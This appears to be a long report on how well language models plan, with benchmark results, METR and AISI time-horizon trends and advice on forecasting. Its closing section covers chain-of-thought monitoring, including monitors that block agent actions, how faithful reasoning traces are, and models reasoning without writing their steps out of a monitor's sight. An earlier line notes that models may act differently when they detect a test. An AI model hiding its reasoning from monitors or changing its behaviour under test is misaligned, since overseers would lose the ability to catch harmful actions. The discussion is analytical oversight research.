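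The cautious and bold agents solved about the same number of problems, but the cautious ones made far fewer failed attempts. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls, but only when the prompt gave them statistics about the layout, such as how often one room lies west of another. Some bold agents treated a connection that held 83% of the time as almost certain. The cautious agents never received these statistics, so the drop in model calls may be due to better information as much as to boldness.

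### The same tasks, planned and acted out

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 50 tasks from five domains: Blocksworld, carrying balls with two grippers, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers, and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten of the tasks cannot be solved. The models saw only descriptions in ordinary English, while a program checked every action against a hidden PDDL version of the task.

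When planning in advance, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. When acting, it used some tools to inspect the state and others to change it. An impossible action ended the episode immediately, on the grounds that it could do real damage in a hospital or a data centre.

The study covers four models, six ways of prompting them for a plan and three designs of agent, for a total of 1,800 episodes. All four are chat models from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them are the small, cheap versions. The researchers left out reasoning models on purpose, because the prompting methods were invented for models without long reasoning of their own. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks:

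| Model | Planning in advance, plain prompt (%) | Planning in advance, best prompt (%) | Acting, best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

The comparison slightly favors planning in advance because it takes the best of six prompts but the best of only three agents. Even so, the plain prompt beat the best agent for every model. The simplest agent, ReAct, which writes a line of reasoning before each tool call, did at least as well as the two more elaborate ones. One of those had a second copy of the model review each action first. The reviewer barely reduced the number of impossible actions, and its objections used up so many calls that the agent ran out of budget in 15% of its episodes on solvable tasks.

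About two thirds of the acting episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. The instructions advised the agents to check the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks.

The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Even this figure overstates their ability, because 13 of the 22 successes in advance planning came from a single task in which neither gripper could ever pick anything up. They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes. o1-preview had done somewhat better on impossible Blocksworld problems, so reasoning training may help, but the two sets of problems are too different to compare directly.

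### Why acting should never be harder

Acting gives a model more options than planning in advance, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Take any model that plans in advance, and build an agent from it as follows:

1. The agent makes four inspecting calls, which return the goal, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state. Together these contain everything in the written description.
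2. It works out a complete plan, exactly as the model would have done in advance.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then reports that it has finished.

The rules involve no chance, so any plan the verifier would accept also works in the simulator. This agent therefore succeeds whenever the advance planner does, provided it has enough calls. The budget was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. A ten-action task allowed 30 calls, and the agent needs 4 + 10 + 1 = 15. If it also checked the state before every action, it would still need only 25.

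The proof is sound, but it concerns the best agent someone could build from a model. ReAct has the model make one call at a time and does not require it to finish a plan before the first move. The result therefore rules out the environment as the cause of the gap, leaving the agent's design and the model's usual behavior as possible causes.

The lack of checking can't be the whole explanation either, since a model planning in advance doesn't check anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents commit to actions before they have a full plan. That fits the results, but they didn't test it. An easy test would be to tell the same agents to write a complete plan first and then follow it.

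### Trips and shopping carts

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, requires the agent to find most of the facts itself. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In a travel task, the agent has to produce an itinerary for several days, scheduled to the minute, with every cost added up. It has nine search tools and a database of about 7,700 records per task. In a shopping task, it has to fill a cart within a budget, and a more expensive item sometimes lowers the total because it unlocks a coupon.

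Some obstacles appear only in the search results, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four. A trip counts as correct only if it passes 21 feasibility checks in eight categories and meets every personal request, while a shopping cart must match the correct cart exactly.

These are the scores on the leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* site, last revised in March 2026:

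| Model | Trips entirely correct (%) | Carts entirely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 6.7 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 0.4 | 13.1 |

The shopping scores are somewhat suspect. The March version changed several tasks and corrected errors in the answer key, and DeepSeek V3.2's score without thinking rose from 10.6% to 38.0%. The travel scores did not change. Reasoning usually helps a lot, as the two versions of GPT-5.2 show, though Qwen-3.5-Plus did slightly better overall with thinking off.

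Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.7% is surprisingly low for a model that solved 233 of 360 formal planning problems. The prompts for those problems contained every relevant fact, whereas here the model had to look facts up. Zhang and colleagues found that models that made more tool calls generally scored higher on the travel tasks, and GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip.

Under the strict scoring, one small error is also enough to fail a trip. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the feasibility categories on average and met all the personal requests in 83.3% of trips. If these failures were independent, about 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of its trips would be flawless, which is close to the actual 35%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 24%, far below its actual 61.5%. Its errors must be concentrated in a minority of trips, so it completes more flawless trips than GPT-5.2 despite scoring slightly worse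 on the individual measures.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problem was a plan whose parts didn't fit together, such as one with overlapping activities or a set of coupons that didn't give the lowest total. They counted 101 such errors in 80 failed trip plans and 52 in 60 failed shopping carts. The model also skipped searches for travel times, and sometimes found the right price but wrote down a different one.

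Almost all of this was avoidable. The travel-planning agent only looks things up and doesn't book anything, so it can freely revise any part of the itinerary until it submits the final version. It fails because it doesn't detect that something is wrong.

*DeepPlanning*'s requests stay fixed once the user has made them. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added bad weather, closures and changes of mind over 570 turns of conversation. At each turn the agent had to produce a plan, ask a question or report that no solution existed. All 18 models tested were unreliable at this choice and often dropped requirements the traveller had mentioned earlier. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, chose the right kind of response most often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at keeping earlier requirements.

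### From link to link

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another within 30 clicks by following links. The model sees the titles of up to 50 links, the target and the pages it has already visited. The game's copy of Wikipedia has 549,232 pages, each reachable from every other. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in easy games, five or six in medium games, and seven or eight in hard games.

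| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| R1 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat model) | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |

The test has only 100 hard games, so the ranking of GPT-5, Claude and R1 on them is probably due to chance. Still, R1 was about a year older than the best models in the test and performed about as well as most of them.

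The models usually started sensibly. From a page about a small French commune, with the blood protein fibrin as the target, Gemini 3 chose "France" and planned a route through health care, medicine and blood. The models struggled when a route failed. In 86% of the hard games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited. It won only 10% of those games, but won every hard game in which it never went back. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then chose the same link again.

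Ziomek and colleagues conclude that models plan well but replan badly. The examples support this, but the strong correlation they report between loops and failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because lost games usually last 30 clicks and so offer more chances to revisit a page than a game that ends after eight. They also count any return to a page as a loop, including a deliberate retreat from a dead end.

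Some losses may have little to do with planning. In one hard game the target was Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian district of Rewari. Gemini 3 reached the Rewari page by its eighth click, then spent most of its remaining clicks going back and forth between that page and a neighbouring one. It had found the right area but lacked the information about which page linked to the village, and looking ahead could not supply it. A systematic search of nearby pages might have found the right page, but the model didn't try one.

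A few lines of code can prevent the loops. In *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) blocked pages a player had already visited and allowed 100 steps. Under these rules, o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 reached the target about as often as people, although people took fewer steps. The human figure is rough because it comes from nine players who reported their own results and had ten minutes per game.

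### The best-looking next step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a general explanation for failures like these. They argue that a model reasoning step by step follows a greedy policy, scoring each possible next action by how good it looks now and taking the one with the highest score. This policy fails whenever the action that looks best leads to a bad outcome, and they argue that better reasoning about single steps can't fix this.

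Sussman's anomaly, with C on A and the goal of A on B and B on C, makes a good test. Count each whole move as one step, and let the score be the number of goal parts that are true afterwards:

| First move | Goal parts true after it | Most goal parts true one move later |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 | 0 |
| C onto the table | 0 | 1 |
| C onto B | 0 | 0 |

The greedy solver puts B on C. B is then the only block it can move, so it has to take B off again, which restores the starting position. It repeats these two moves forever, much like Gemini going back and forth between its two pages. A solver that searches one move further finds that putting B on C only leads back to the start. It puts C on the table instead and finds the rest of the plan from there.

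The example supports Wang and colleagues with the score used so far, but the result changes if the score counts only blocks that are in their final place, along with everything beneath them. Moving C to the table then scores 1, while putting B on C scores 0 because C is still in the wrong place. With this better score and the same decision rule, the greedy solver moves C, then B, then A, and finishes in three moves without looking ahead.

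This matters for their first theorem, which states that if a score ranks action *a* above action *b* in some state, there is an environment where the greedy policy earns nothing and the best policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. The proof only needs an environment where *a* leads to a dead end and *b* to a large reward. But the environment is chosen after the score, whereas a model that reads the rules of a puzzle can adjust its scores to them. Further theorems show that keeping several candidate paths doesn't remove the problem if the same scores rank them, and that looking one step ahead is enough in some environments where every such score fails. However, any fixed lookahead would also fail if a trap lay one step beyond it.

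Any way of choosing actions can be described as taking the highest score, if the score comes from a thorough search. The theorems therefore apply to scores that leave out later consequences. Whether a reasoning model's choices leave them out is an empirical question. The shallow searches in four-in-a-row suggest that models often ignore later consequences, though Gemini's sketched route to fibrin suggests that they sometimes take them into account.

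Wang and colleagues mostly tested Llama and GPT-4o models, which answered questions by following links in a database of facts. When the models chose one step at a time, they took a wrong first step designed to look attractive 55.6% of the time, and recovered from a first mistake 5.4% of the time. The researchers then added a program, FLARE, which simulates several steps ahead, uses the outcomes to re-evaluate the first step, takes only that step, and starts again. FLARE reduced the first figure to 17.8% and raised the second to 29.7%. This is good evidence that chat models benefit from explicit search.

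Evidence from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, suggests that reasoning models can do well without a separate search program. ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time, and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% with no search program, although Wang and colleagues list its lookahead as partial.

A greedy strategy also works fairly well in the Wikipedia game. Hickey and colleagues tested programs that turn each page's summary into a list of numbers and always click the link whose summary is closest to the target's. These programs can't plan, yet many did about as well as the largest open chat models. Seeing summaries helped them somewhat, since the chat models saw only titles. Success in this game is therefore weak evidence of planning, at least when the rules prevent loops.

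### Day-long software tasks

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is hard to reconcile with a 71% loss rate in the hard link-clicking games.

One reason is that the planning tests are out of date. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published in October 2026 but used GPT-4o, and Hickey and colleagues used reasoning models of o3-mini's generation. The *DeepPlanning* leaderboard has no model from the second half of 2026. The study of bold and cautious agents is an exception because it included Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported in August that it scored within a point of some far larger models. In the study of agents, Qwen3.8-27B behaved like the other two models, trading failed attempts against model calls. This result is weak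 evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, for which there are no comparable published results.

Something about the tasks must matter as well as age, because progress differs so much between tests. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the share of correct trips rose from 22.7% to 61.5%, while the share of hard Wikipedia games won went from 18% to 16%.

An agent writing software gets unusually good feedback because it can run the program, read the error message and try again. Feedback from a verifier probably helped o1-preview on large Blocksworld problems in the same way. The travel tools in *DeepPlanning*, by contrast, search for flights and hotels but don't report when an itinerary is over budget.

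An agent that can write code can also write its own checks, such as a script that adds up costs and looks for overlapping times. *TravelEval* (2026) describes a small trial of this approach, in which the coding agent Claude Code handled 250 travel requests. Using the agent brought steady gains on several measures, while elaborate prompting without tools had helped little.

Training probably favours software too. R1's reinforcement learning included thousands of programming problems, but apparently nothing like a travel itinerary. Training on similar tasks does help, though success rates can remain low. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to plan trips passed 9.0% of TravelPlanner, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1. Ziomek and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the link nearest the target, which raised its success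 on easy games from 22.5% to 67.5%. Its success reached only 4.6% on medium games, even though the training included routes of that length, and stayed at zero on hard ones.

Finally, a programmer can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code. Suppose an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and the task takes ten actions. If the first error ends the task, as in the 1,800 episodes, the agent succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If the environment instead rejects a wrong action and allows one retry per step, 0.05² = 0.25% of steps fail, and the agent succeeds about 97.5% of the time.

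That calculation assumes the second try is independent of the first, but the Wikipedia loops show that it often isn't. A second try doesn't help an agent that keeps choosing the same link. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest using a validator to block impossible actions before they take effect, but leave open whether their agents would then recover. Running the same 50 tasks with such a validator and a current reasoning model would show how much of the gap between acting and planning in advance comes from errors the agent had no chance to correct.

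## What test results predict

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, with one attempt at each. Predicting that next year's models will solve more requires more evidence than this score, namely a trend across many models. Predicting that Gemini itself could handle still bigger problems requires its scores at several problem sizes. Predicting that it would give a delivery company a valid plan about two thirds of the time requires repeated trials on the planning tasks the company would actually give it.

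### Task length as a yardstick

Progress is hard to track over several years because models reach near-perfect scores on the tests. o1-preview scored 97.8% on PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems, so later models could improve on it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, a scale with no upper end. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that this scale suits AI agents because they seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

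METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time humans need for a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. These people are new to the task, and somebody who already knew the project would probably be faster. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

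Each agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. If *H* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*P* = *σ*(*β* · log₂(*H*/*t*)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and *β* sets how much each doubling of length hurts. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is 0 and *P* is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

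METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post that quotes METR's results, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points has *β* ≈ 0.565 and gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
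| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve reaches 99% success at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. A model with a "two-hour" horizon may therefore be too unreliable for even ten minutes of unsupervised work.

### The trend since 2019

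In METR's original trend, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Forecasts based on that pace soon proved too low. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

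METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

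Five hours in late 2025 would grow to about 16 hours a year later with a seven-month doubling time, or to about 50 with a 3.6-month doubling time. A 40-hour working week is much closer to the faster pace. The match doesn't independently confirm that pace, though, because METR changed the tasks in between and presumably used its newest measurements to estimate it.

The measurements are also worst at the top of the range. In the January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

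METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But the doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

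### A second measurement, in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures time horizons on its own tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a later and faster estimate for the 80% horizon, and also calculates a figure from METR's data for comparison:

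| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Updated task set | 3.6 months | 10 times |

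Some news reports in November, including Faisal's, gave the doubling time in METR's original chart as about four months. That pace fits only the models released since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

The agreement between the two organizations is reassuring because they use different tasks. But AISI also no longer has tasks long enough to find every model's limit. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, completed all six every time. Both it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new pace or an isolated jump. Because a model's horizon is estimated from where it starts to fail, a test it always passes can only put a lower limit on that horizon.

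Both trends also concern work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply there, as the account of R1's rewards showed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's update supports the warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models are improving at this task too, since Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. There is too little data of this kind to calculate a doubling time.

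### From an easy problem to a harder one

Planning research from 2022 to 2024 shows that scores on one set of problems or models can be a very poor predictor of scores on another. *LLMs Can't Plan*, a 2024 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, had good evidence about the chat models it tested. Its title was a poor forecast, because o1-preview solved nearly all of the standard small Blocksworld problems about seven months later.

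The researchers had a fair point that some problems need more computation than an immediate answer allows, but they gave no reason why nobody would train a model to write at length first. They generalized to all language models from a feature of the generation they could test. It would have been safer to conclude that models that write little before answering will fail.

Small test problems made prediction less reliable, leading to both overestimates and underestimates. o1-preview's score on problems with three to five blocks would have suggested that it had mastered Blocksworld, yet it failed on most problems with 6 to 20. About a year and a half later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a set with up to 477 blocks, so o1-preview's failures didn't show that reasoning models can't handle large problems. Apple's puzzle experiments, published in June 2025, were outdated as a forecast even sooner,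 when GPT-5, which can add up more than 2,000 numbers without a mistake, came out that August.

Forecasters can make better predictions by testing problems of several sizes and measuring how success falls as size increases. When longer problems only add more of the same steps, the horizon-length formula roughly predicts success from the accuracy of each step. The formula fails when longer problems also require different decisions, and length can then make a problem look harder or easier than it is. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-seat boat.

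Human completion time has the same weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that does well on 3-minute tasks will probably do well on 20-minute ones, but its results on those short tasks are not good evidence that it can do an afternoon's work.

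### Tests that trail the models

Developers have usually replaced a model by the time its score is published. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and when it added a figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Academic papers take far longer. The strongest model with published results on a broad set of formal planning problems is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026.

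Results from other fields show how much can change in the meantime. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run code, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and other physicists much longer.

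One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a particular four-dimensional set-up. The prompt gives the general approach, comparing two sets of surfaces, but not the steps. The agent has to find an earlier paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations, write a program that solves them and handles the points where they break down, and get the answer from the output. This took a co-author of the earlier paper about a day. The agent must choose several steps that depend on one another, so the task involves planning, though in a looser sense than Blocksworld.

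Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them. They point out that the test leaves out other work physicists have to do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and turning them into calculations. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can find and carry out a familiar kind of plan in an unfamiliar case.

Khanna, Putterman and Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to develop a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. They posted it on November 23, 2026, about a week after the model's release. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas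 were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The model could not have copied the method from existing text, because nobody had found it before.

This achievement can't be converted into a planning score, because a solved problem doesn't show how many attempts failed and because models' abilities are uneven. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did well on formal planning problems but planned almost no trips entirely correctly. The physics and spanning-tree results do show that the scores of o1-preview, or even GPT-5, shouldn't be used to estimate what current models can't do.

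Old tests can also mislead because some answers are marked wrong through a fault in the test. A model that scores 95% may therefore have answered some of the other 5% correctly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found faulty evaluations and models close to the maximum score. Chandra and colleagues had to adjust their own grading after discovering that two of their 50 questions left a convention unspecified.

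### Right once and right every time

Most scores come from one attempt at each question or an average over several. Someone who relies on a model needs to know whether it will be right again when the request is worded slightly differently.

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

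If a model that is wrong 3% of the time always failed the same questions, it would still score 97% when consistency was required. Assuming that the variants are no harder than the originals, the fall to 86% means that the errors are spread over about 14% of the questions, and that the model gets each of these wrong roughly a fifth of the time. A user who tries one of them once will probably see a right answer and conclude that the model can be trusted with it.

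Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 86% figure is therefore a poor estimate for planning problems written in words. But a long plan is similarly strict, because every step must be right on the same run.

On METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the average success rate is 50%, but six attempts would produce at least one success on only about 66% of the tasks. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the figure would be 98%. Retrying therefore helps on fewer tasks than the average suggests. But the model is dependable on the tasks it can do, so a company learns more from running its own task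 ten times than from any published average.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

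Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. In these data, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. Naam argues that waiting won't close the gap, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark horizons between June and October 2026.

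The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from Epoch AI's general capability index. Employees may also assign some impossible tasks, which nobody would include in a benchmark. Naam discusses this objection. The direction of the gap is much better supported, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

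### One model, several scores

A model's score on a fixed set of questions depends most on how many tokens it may use. In *DeepPlanning*, GPT-5.2 planned about a third of its trips correctly with high reasoning and almost none with reasoning off. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and all six every time without it. With no limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A fixed limit is right for comparing models, but it understates what a determined attacker with more money could do. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that even more would help.

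Tools also affect scores, though sometimes only slightly. Without web search or access to research papers, GPT-6 Astra's score on the physics problems fell from 98% to 92%, a difference of three problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, fell from 54% to 50%. Many of the problems depend on published formulas, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the literature. Using memorized knowledge isn't cheating, and it is useful, but it won't help with a company's private rules or a paper published last week.

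Contamination is a more serious problem. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, and a high score may then only show that the model remembers them. Using unpublished questions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. Generating new problems, as Corrêa and colleagues did, is safer because the model has no old answers to remember.

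Versions of a model with the same name can also differ. AISI tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview from different points in its development. The newer one completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which affects predictions of their conduct more than predictions of their skill.

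### What to put in a forecast

AISI's results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task and AISI's own set-up, should succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test. This prediction is a good example to follow because it specifies the model, token budget, tools, success rate and type of task, and another laboratory could check it.

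Leaving out any of these can greatly change the meaning. Faisal's summary gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a working week but doesn't state the success level. GPT-5's horizon was more than two hours at a 50% success level but only 25 minutes at 80%.

A forecast about future models also needs a date, and for planning it should fix the size of the problems and the number of attempts, because a claim like "Models will soon plan as well as classical planners" is too vague to test. A testable forecast would be that by the end of 2027, a public model will solve at least 40 of 45 new Rovers problems of the sizes Corrêa and colleagues used. The problems would use random strings for names, and the model would get one attempt at each, with no tools and at most 65,536 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 Rovers problems with the ordinary names.

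## Reading the reasoning to oversee the plan

Test scores measure a model's average performance, but they don't show whether an agent's current plan is sound or whether the agent is still pursuing the goal its user set. Reasoning models write at length before they act, so an overseer can try to find out by reading their reasoning. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), it is common practice to have a second language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, so that the second model can block an action before it does harm.

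In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations made the case for this in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called it a unique opportunity, because a system that "thinks" in human language may write down its intention to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might not last. The case depends on four premises:

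1. A model has to write down any plan that is hard to work out.
2. A reader can understand what the model writes.
3. What the model writes bears on what it does.
4. Further training will not undo any of this.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace and actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

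A reasoning trace can be unfaithful and still useful. Suppose an agent has €900 to book a trip. In its trace, it compares two hotels, says it picked one because it was cheaper, and calculates a total of €870. In fact, the agent favours whichever hotel the search lists first, and would have found a reason to pick the other if the order had been reversed. The trace leaves this out, but it shows the agent adding up the flights, hotel and museum tickets and forgetting a €45 airport transfer. Anyone who reads it can predict that the trip will cost €915 and can stop the booking.

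The reverse is also possible. A trace that records every influence on the answer is useless to a monitor that can't follow it.

An overseer needs a model to be monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* measured this property with a broad set of tests and found that monitors reading the trace did better than those seeing only the actions. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. The leading models at the time were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

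### What a model can leave unwritten

The plans that models can hold in their hidden states are still too short for most planning problems.

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, at least in mathematics. UK AISI tested this ability, and according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

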